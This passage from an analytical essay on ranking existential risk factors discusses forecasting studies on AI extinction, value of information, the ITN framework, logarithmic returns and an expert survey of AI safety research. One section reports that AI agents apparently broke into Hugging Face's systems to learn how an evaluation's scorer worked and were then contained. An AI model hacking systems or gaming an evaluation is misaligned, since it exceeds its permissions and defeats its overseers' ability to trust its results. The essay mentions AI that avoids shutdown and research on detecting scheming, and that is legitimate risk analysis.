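Most real risk factors lack figures like those for the sensors. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the value of information by asking people how much they expect to change their minds.

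In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record on short-range questions. Each gave a probability of extinction and named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would change that probability a lot. The interviewers usually asked for one event at each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

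Staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee worried that AI might leave large numbers of people without control over their own lives. The resulting question resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy.

Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues chose 11 for a longer survey and later added two more. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 11. Eleven experts worried about AI answered random selections from the longer survey. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent and the experts at 17 per cent.

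The measure of informativeness compares a person's present belief with what they would believe after learning whether an event E had happened. Let u be their present probability of the outcome X. If their probability changed to p, the size of the change would be

D(p) = p × ln(p / u) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − u))

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if p equals u and grows as p moves away from u. The expected change is

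P(E) × D(P(X | E)) + (1 − P(E)) × D(P(X | not E))

Someone who is almost sure that X won't happen has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide by the largest score that person could get, which is the score for learning outright whether X will happen:

maximum = −u × ln(u) − (1 − u) × ln(1 − u)

The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about X that they expect the answer to remove. The scores for some of the questions were:

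| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of voting, money, travel or similar, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
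| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and cheap to make, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Even the best of these questions would reduce the average superforecaster's uncertainty by less than a tenth. Experts and superforecasters would also learn from different things, so a research programme on whether AI can be aligned might change many experts' minds without changing the superforecasters'.

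Both top scores among superforecasters depend heavily on a single person. For the question about people locked out of voting or money, one forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent, the event at 0.5 per cent, and extinction given the event at 10 per cent, which gives a score of 25 per cent of the maximum. The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is a fair reason to study the question further, but the average of 3.55 per cent shouldn't be taken as the group's view.

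They also compared their questions with ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of their 13 questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions about events by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. If the two sets were equally informative, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40 (p = 0.025). For later dates, their questions were 11 times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

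The comparison is less impressive than "nine times" sounds. The websites' users had made those questions popular for other reasons, and two of them, on AI films and on chess, scored zero. Leaving out the one forecaster's answer about people locked out of voting or money would reduce the ratio for 2030 from nine to about six. Still, spending an hour with an expert and then drafting carefully seems to produce better questions than choosing the ones that attract the most forecasters.

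In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, they expected to raise their probability of extinction about 11-fold if all four alarming events happened, and to cut it to about a third if none did. But two of the seven had already raised their estimates about fourfold since the first survey, from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and from 1 to 4.2 per cent, before the answer to any of the questions was known. Events in the news or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. Predicted changes of belief are hard to trust when the starting estimates move this much.

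Many forecasters also struggled to give consistent answers. If someone gives extinction a probability of 0.1 per cent and an event a probability of 20 per cent, their probability of extinction given the event can't exceed 0.5 per cent. The survey software had to prompt people to correct answers that broke this rule.

### The adversarial collaboration

A second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), examined which facts might bring people who disagree about AI closer together. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The worried group were experts recommended by the funder and the effective altruism community, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

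The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. The median worried estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the median sceptical estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Several people who changed their minds credited events outside the project, such as politicians' attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

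One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The median worried participant thought such a finding 25 per cent likely, and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it didn't, the worried group would become slightly less worried.

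To measure how much answering a question might reduce disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each worried participant and calculated how far apart the two would expect to be once they knew the answer. For the median pair, learning the answer to the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

There is a reason to expect an effect this small. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that if one question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The sceptics also thought most of the alarming events were very unlikely. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned the longer run. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, which the worried group put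 at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent.

The answers to six of the questions would not have changed the median belief in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average more than 4 per cent a year until 2030, and whether the government would require tests of AI models before release. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how this can happen with a participant it calls Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent. Eve saw a 15 per cent chance of a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least a hundred people, but would still have put the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent if the attack happened.

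A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### The questions in 2026

The METR question remains open until 2030, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to it. METR investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part. The attack is a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, which the sceptics had said would change their minds. But breaking into a company's systems is different from replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

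The attack more closely matches the question about developers who try to shut down an expensive system. That question counts hacking as a form of power-seeking, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. But METR thought the attack was mainly a way to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Whoever settles the question would have to decide whether the attack was power-seeking and whether containing the agents amounted to disabling them.

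The answer to the revenue question is "yes" if revenue from deep learning at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to at least one of four named market-research firms. OpenAI's revenue has grown fast enough so far. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later. But the question covers the whole market, and a single two-year period of slower growth would make the answer "no". In 2023 the superforecasters put the chance of "yes" at 33 per cent, and the worried experts put it at 17 per cent.

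Since then, the institute has found that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. In September 2025, it checked some of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risks. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) also concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

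These errors affect the informativeness scores, because each score depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. They can also affect the forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent if METR finds the dangerous capabilities and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. If the sceptic thinks such a finding has a 1 per cent chance, the overall risk is about 0.11 per cent. If the sceptic accepted the worried group's 25 per cent instead, the overall risk would be about 0.33 per cent, three times as high, even if the sceptic still thought the capabilities were no more dangerous than before.

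### A change of belief is not a change of decision

The institute's scores measure how much people expect to change their beliefs, but a belief can change a great deal without affecting any decision. In the worked case, learning the true crisis probability would move the estimated probability of war from 0.004 to either 0.0013 or 0.0067. This knowledge scores about 3.8 per cent on the institute's measure, which would rank second among the superforecasters' questions. The formula doesn't include the options being chosen between, so the score is the same whether the rival programme saves 0.001, which makes the knowledge worth 0.000425, or 0.0001, which makes it worth nothing.

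A question can also be valuable even if it scores zero. Suppose the government will toss a coin to choose between two sensor designs, one of which halves false alarms while the other does nothing. Learning which design works doesn't change a forecaster's probability of war, because the coin is still as likely to pick the right one. But if the government learned this, it could buy the working design and expect to reduce the probability of war by 0.0015 instead of 0.00075. That knowledge is worth more to the government than knowing how likely crises are.

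One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high. If a government agreed, research into which figure was correct would have no value to it, even though the research might settle a famous dispute. The government would do better to spend the money on finding out which policies work.

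Before commissioning research, a funder can ask what probability would lead it to act differently and how likely a study is to move its estimate past that point. A funder that puts a risk at 0.1 per cent and would act at 1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance that a study will raise its estimate that far, because a higher chance would imply a present estimate above 0.1 per cent. This limit depends on the funder's own beliefs, so a funder whose beliefs are badly wrong may also undervalue the research that would correct them.

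### Signs and causes

An event can be a strong sign of danger even if preventing it would not reduce that danger. In the invented example, panic buying of tinned food scores about 7.7 per cent on the institute's measure, higher than any of the superforecasters' questions about AI, but rationing tinned food would not make war less likely. Readiness to launch on warning scores zero because everybody already knows that forces stand ready, even though ending it would remove three-quarters of the risk.

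McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees need not be causal and that they did not ask interviewees about causes. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their wording let participants either estimate the effect of an event with everything else held equal or consider everything that the event would reveal about the world. They believe most participants considered what the event would reveal. For example, a new law on AI might lower the risk, but its passage might also show that AI had become alarming enough to force politicians to act. A forecaster could therefore be more worried after the law passed without thinking that the law was harmful.

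The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI. If people with such a good record changed their minds, they would probably have learned something important. But persuading them to lower their estimates wouldn't make AI safer. Similarly, the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction slightly less likely if no aligned and generally capable AI existed by 2070, perhaps because that would suggest that no generally capable AI existed, aligned or not. That doesn't mean that preventing alignment would reduce the risk.

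Warning shots, meaning accidents or attacks that alert people to a danger before a catastrophe, are harder to interpret. They are evidence that AI is dangerous, but they may also frighten governments into acting. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration answered two versions of a question about warning shots that grow more severe. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the events didn't happen was 23 per cent on both versions. If the events did happen, it was 37 per cent on one version and 17 per cent on the other. A reader of *Conditional Trees* asked why its experts associated a warning shot with a much higher risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a few experts had answered, and that people might respond less well to being locked out of voting or bank accounts than to large numbers of deaths.

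These answers can help a government decide how worried to be after a warning shot, but they don't show whether it should publicise the next one. That requires asking how likely a catastrophe would be if the government published the details of an accident that had already happened, and how likely if it kept them secret. Because the accident is the same in both cases, the difference measures the effect of publication. McCaslin and colleagues plan something similar for a later stage of their work, when they would ask experts and forecasters which policies would reduce a risk most and what those policies would cost.

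## Comparing factors and dividing effort among them

A funder who has applied the tests to several factors still has to choose between them. Suppose the funder has found a $100 million project for each of four factors in the invented example.

- Better sensors have an 80 per cent chance of halving serious false alarms, which would lower the ten-year probability of inadvertent nuclear war by 0.0015. A campaign to end launch on warning is also running, with a 10 per cent chance of success, and the sensors make no difference if it succeeds. They are therefore worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.0015 = 0.00108.
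- The campaign would lower the probability of war by 0.003 if it succeeded, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003.
- Crisis diplomacy, with a 60 per cent chance of moving the probability of a crisis in the right direction, is worth 0.00006.
- Protection against solar storms is worth 0.00001, even if it is certain to work.

| Project | Reduction if the factor disappeared | Expected reduction from the project |
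|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | 0.003 | 0.00108 |
| Campaign against launch on warning | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Crisis diplomacy | 0.003 | 0.00006 |
| Protection against solar storms | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

False alarms, launch on warning and crises matter equally, but the best of the three projects is worth 18 times as much as the worst. The campaign would do twice as much good as the sensors if both succeeded, but it ranks second because it will probably fail.

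The ranking changes as the funder spends money. With the sensors in place, the campaign adds only 0.00018, because less danger is left for it to remove. If the funder pays for both, the value of crisis diplomacy on this route falls from 0.00006 to about 0.00003. An analyst should therefore recalculate the list after each choice instead of working down the original one. A funder who can afford only one project should compare 0.0012, the value of the sensors without a campaign, with 0.003 times the campaign's chance of success. The campaign is worth more if that chance is above 40 per cent.

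Costs matter just as much. If the campaign cost $20 million, it would reduce the risk more per dollar than the sensors. A funder with $100 million might still prefer the sensors unless it had another good use for the remaining $80 million. Funders can add research projects to the same list, counting their value of information as the benefit.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few real factors come with a costed project and a probability of success. Many funders use a rougher method, which scores a problem on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later worked on the three layers of defence, gave it a quantitative form in 2014. Each part is a ratio:

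- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollars

When we multiply the three, everything cancels except the good done per extra dollar. Tractability has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, because it measures progress per percentage increase in resources, while neglectedness accounts for the size of the existing budget.

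Suppose governments have already spent $1 billion on preventing false alarms. Another $100 million for sensors is a 10 per cent increase, and it should solve 40 per cent of the problem on average (an 80 per cent chance of halving it). Solving all of it would lower the probability of war by 0.003. The calculation is then

0.003 × (0.4 / 0.1) × (0.1 / $100 million) = 0.0012 per $100 million

This is the value of the sensors without the campaign. If governments had already spent $10 billion, neglectedness would be a tenth as large and tractability ten times as large, and the answer would be the same. Knowing past spending helps only someone who doesn't already know what the next $100 million will achieve, and only if past spending indicates how hard further progress will be.

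### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt's reason for thinking that it does starts from ignorance. In a post from July 2014, Cotton-Barratt considered one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest power of ten. In his model, spending achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold D, and then it solves the whole problem. Someone who has little idea of D can spread their probability evenly over the powers of ten between the lowest plausible value, x, and the highest, y. This gives

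P(solved by the time spending reaches z) = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, each doubling of total spending adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $5 billion to $10 billion. Returns are logarithmic, so equal percentage increases in spending bring equal gains, and each dollar adds less than the one before.

If people have already spent z without success, the threshold must be higher than z, and the chance that one more unit of spending solves the problem is about

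1 / (z × ln(y / z))

If $10 million has been spent on a problem without success, another $1 million has about a 1.4 per cent chance of solving it. After $100 million, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, which is the case for favouring neglected problems.

In December 2014, Cotton-Barratt used the same model to estimate what the extra spending is worth. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, the value of an extra dollar is k × B / z. The three terms correspond to tractability, importance and neglectedness, although he had not set out to derive the framework. He divides tractability further:

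k = θ × p / ln(y / z)

Here p is the probability that people will solve the problem by the time total spending reaches y, and θ corrects for how plausible success is at the present level of spending. For a quick estimate, he leaves out θ and divides by yearly spending instead of total spending. For fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would bring benefits worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then produces 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22 of benefit. He describes the inputs as guesses and thinks the result mainly justifies a more careful calculation.

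Whole fields of research may behave similarly. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many problems whose difficulties range over several powers of ten and are unrelated to their benefits. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit. He finds much the same pattern if they start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort required. If they work on everything at once, returns usually diminish a little more slowly.

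There is some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that new drugs have accumulated at a roughly steady pace in the United States while research spending grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. He acknowledges that other things may also have slowed drug development. He also cites a study of contributors to scientific fields that found logarithmic growth in mature fields but faster growth in young ones. Someone who studies a risk factor that few people have looked at may therefore do better than the formula suggests.

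The logarithmic model doesn't fit every problem. If a solution includes a predictable task that costs $1 billion, the first $1 million has almost no chance of completing it. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems of unknown difficulty with jobs like giving every child a laptop, whose cost people can estimate fairly well. Buying sensors for a warning network is closer to the laptop example, so an engineer's estimate of what the network would cost, and how well half of it would work, is a better guide than the model.

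### A hundredfold range of tractability

Some effective altruists go further and conclude from logarithmic returns that most problems people seriously consider lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Their baseline is a problem that doubling the resources would have a 10 per cent chance of solving. If a problem were ten times as tractable, doubling the resources would almost certainly solve it, and such problems are rare. If it were a tenth as tractable, it would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the present resources, to get the same 10 per cent chance. With that much, people would probably have a better chance of solving most problems that have a solution.

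If this is correct, tractability should rarely decide the ranking, because importance and neglectedness can vary by factors of thousands or millions. But the argument depends on three assumptions: that returns are roughly logarithmic, that a solution is possible, and that somebody has a plan for finding it. They are least likely to hold for factors that fail the tests.

An uncontrollable factor can easily fall outside the range. Suppose each project in the invented example doubles past spending on its factor. The sensors would solve 40 per cent of their problem on average. Diplomacy with a 60 per cent chance of moving crises in the right direction would solve 2 per cent, a twentieth as much, which is still within the range. With a 51 per cent chance, it would solve 0.2 per cent, or one two-hundredth as much. With an even chance it would solve nothing, and with a lower chance it would make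 crises more likely. Both of these last results fall outside the range, because it includes only positive multiples.

Cotton-Barratt's formula partly allows for this. He says that a very small p, as with a perpetual motion machine, would "kill the tractability", and so would a very small θ, as with sending people to other stars. Only the remaining part, 1 / ln(y / z), is unlikely to vary by much more than a factor of ten. His formula doesn't allow for spending that makes the problem worse, because in his model extra effort can only help or be wasted.

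A different problem arises when one factor screens off another. If launch on warning ended, false alarms would be just as tractable, so the claim about their tractability could be correct even though work on them would be worthless.

The rule of thumb can also make an unchanged project look better when someone redefines the problem. If an enthusiast describes protection against solar storms as work on inadvertent nuclear war, the importance of the problem rises 400-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.004. The same protection solves a share of the new problem that is 400 times smaller, so the two changes should cancel. But if the enthusiast assumes that tractability fell at most a hundredfold, and if little money is going to the rest of the problem, the project seems at least four times as good as before.

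The hundredfold range is therefore a reasonable starting point for a factor that nobody has examined. Once an analyst has checked whether another factor screens it off and whether anyone can control it, those findings should replace the rule of thumb.

### Dividing resources in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks how the whole world should divide its effort among existential risks. If the risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, he recommends giving each one resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk.

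Ord's rule applies to the world's total spending, and a single funder shouldn't divide its own budget the same way. Suppose two risks are equally large, and the world spends $90 million a year on one and $10 million on the other. The rule would give each $50 million. Someone with an extra $5 million should spend all of it on the second risk, at least if other funders don't respond by withdrawing their money.

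Critics of the chapter objected in 2022 that Ord spends most of his effort on how large the risks are and hardly any on how tractable they are, although he agrees that tractability matters. They also pointed out that he states the proportional rule without proving it. Ord credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, who offers it only as a conjecture in what appears to be the source. Cotton-Barratt suggests that if we know the benefits of solving problems but not how difficult they are, we should work on all of them at once and divide resources in proportion to the benefits.

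The missing proof is short if returns are logarithmic. An extra dollar spent on a risk then does k × B / z of good, where B is now the size of the risk. Spending is best divided when the last dollar does equal good on every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would do more good. If k is the same for every risk, B / z must be the same too, so spending must be proportional to the size of the risk. The result also holds if the values of k are unknown but have the same expected value. The rule may fail if returns are not logarithmic.

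The complaint about tractability is harder to answer. If k differs, spending should be proportional to k × B. Under the proportional rule, Ord's figures imply spending about 17 times as much on great-power war as on the direct risk from climate change. If great-power war were a tenth as tractable, the ratio should be only 1.7 to 1. The critics think such differences are likely. For example, they argue that people understand the threat from engineered diseases well enough to see what engineering and policy work would reduce it, while nobody has a precise account of how AI might go wrong. That comparison dates from 2022 and is open to dispute, but it is an attempt to estimate relative tractability, which Ord does not do.

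Ord suggests in a note that a given effort may change the odds of a catastrophe by a fixed factor. Halving the odds would lower a 50 per cent risk to 33 per cent, a 1 per cent risk to 0.5 per cent, and a 99 per cent risk to 98 per cent. The medium-sized risk falls the most in percentage points. But halving the odds removes nearly half of any small risk, which is a reason to treat small risks as equally tractable.

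Another problem with the rule is that risk factors' contributions overlap. In the invented example, false alarms, launch on warning and crises all account for the same 0.003. Together they would receive three times as much money as a separate danger that also contributed 0.003 but had only one named factor. An analyst could attract more money to a route just by dividing it into more factors. It is safer to divide resources among separate routes first, then choose the best projects within each.

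### Asking experts for scores

When nobody can estimate tractability from a model, a funder can ask people who work on the problem. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in these areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the broad categories they knew about and rated areas within them.

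For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These were the top six:

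| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
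| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order of the top areas means very little, because only three people rated the importance of the area in first place. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth. The area in sixth place has 16 ratings on each scale, so there is better evidence that experts in general think well of it. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, and they advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

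A different group of people rated each area, which makes the scores hard to compare. An area may rank highly because its specialists give generous scores, or because people tend to think well of the subject they chose to work on. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for either effect.

Even with thousands of replies, the product would not measure risk reduction per dollar. Someone can strongly agree that an area would "significantly" reduce risk whether they expect a reduction of 5 per cent or 50 per cent. The highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, and the 15 areas on the published shortlist all score between 17 and 21.25. The scores therefore can't show a difference as large as the one in the invented example, where the sensors are worth 108 times as much as protection against solar storms.

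The importance question also assumes that somebody implements the solutions, and neither score includes the chance that this will happen, which a funder needs to know. For example, tests for dangerous abilities reduce risk only if a developer or government acts on the results. The questions also don't cover whether success in one area would make another unnecessary. They partly cover neglectedness, because asking what another $10 million would achieve may lead people to consider how much others already spend.

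The importance and tractability scores are more informative separately than multiplied together. Access control, which limits who can use a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and secure supply chains scored 4.57 and 3.00. The products of these scores are modest, but a government with $1 billion might find both areas excellent choices, because the tractability question was only about $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders with larger budgets or more patience.

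The survey is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area they considered both important and tractable, and testing and monitoring did well across many areas. A funder could reasonably look there first, then ask what each project would change and for whom.

### Working rules

Doing the tests in the right order can save a lot of work. Suppose reading a causal map takes one day and eliminates 30 per cent of candidate factors, while studying controllability takes ten days and eliminates 60 per cent. The average candidate takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 days if the analyst starts with the map, and 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 days if the analyst starts with controllability. If the test results are independent, the analyst should start with the test that has the highest chance of eliminating a factor per day of work.

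That calculation assumes the tests are always accurate. In *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, Soloviev and Halpern (2022) study the harder problem of how to use limited resources when several signals are unreliable, as when an animal is deciding whether food is safe. For risk factors, the loss from a quick test that often rejects good candidates may outweigh the effort it saves.

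How much more to study a factor before deciding on it depends on how much would be lost by studying a bad factor further or by dropping a good one. Suppose another month of study would cost $1 million and show whether a factor is worth working on, and that dropping a good factor would lose $50 million of benefit beyond what the money could achieve elsewhere. The study is then worth paying for if the factor has more than a 2 per cent chance of being good. At this stage, an analyst should reject a factor only when the evidence against it is strong.

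Paying for a $100 million project is different from paying for more study, because a mistake wastes far more money and may also raise the risk. Diplomacy between rivals, for example, might do so. A factor can therefore be worth studying further even if a programme to influence it isn't worth funding.

The mistake of dropping a good factor is also harder to discover. A government that buys useless sensors may notice that false alarms are as common as before. Once it has dropped solar storms from the list, nobody is looking for evidence that they matter. A funder should therefore write down, with each verdict, what would reopen it. For the four projects, still at equal cost, the record might be:

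| Factor | Verdict | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Buy the sensors | Leaders become much more willing to act on an alarm, or launch on warning seems likely to end |
| Launch on warning | Fund the campaign next | Its chance of success reaches 40 per cent, which would make it as good a single purchase as the sensors |
| Crises | Prepare for them but don't try to prevent them | A programme with the same 60 per cent chance could shift their probability by 0.1 instead of 0.02, which would make it as good as the campaign |
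| Solar storms | Drop | Alarm records show that storms cause a tenth of serious false alarms, which would make protection as good as the campaign |

Each entry also needs a review date and a named reviewer. For solar storms, the reviewer could spend an afternoon each year checking the alarm records. For launch on warning, the reviewer needs to consult people who follow relations between the two governments, and consult them again whenever either country changes its leaders.
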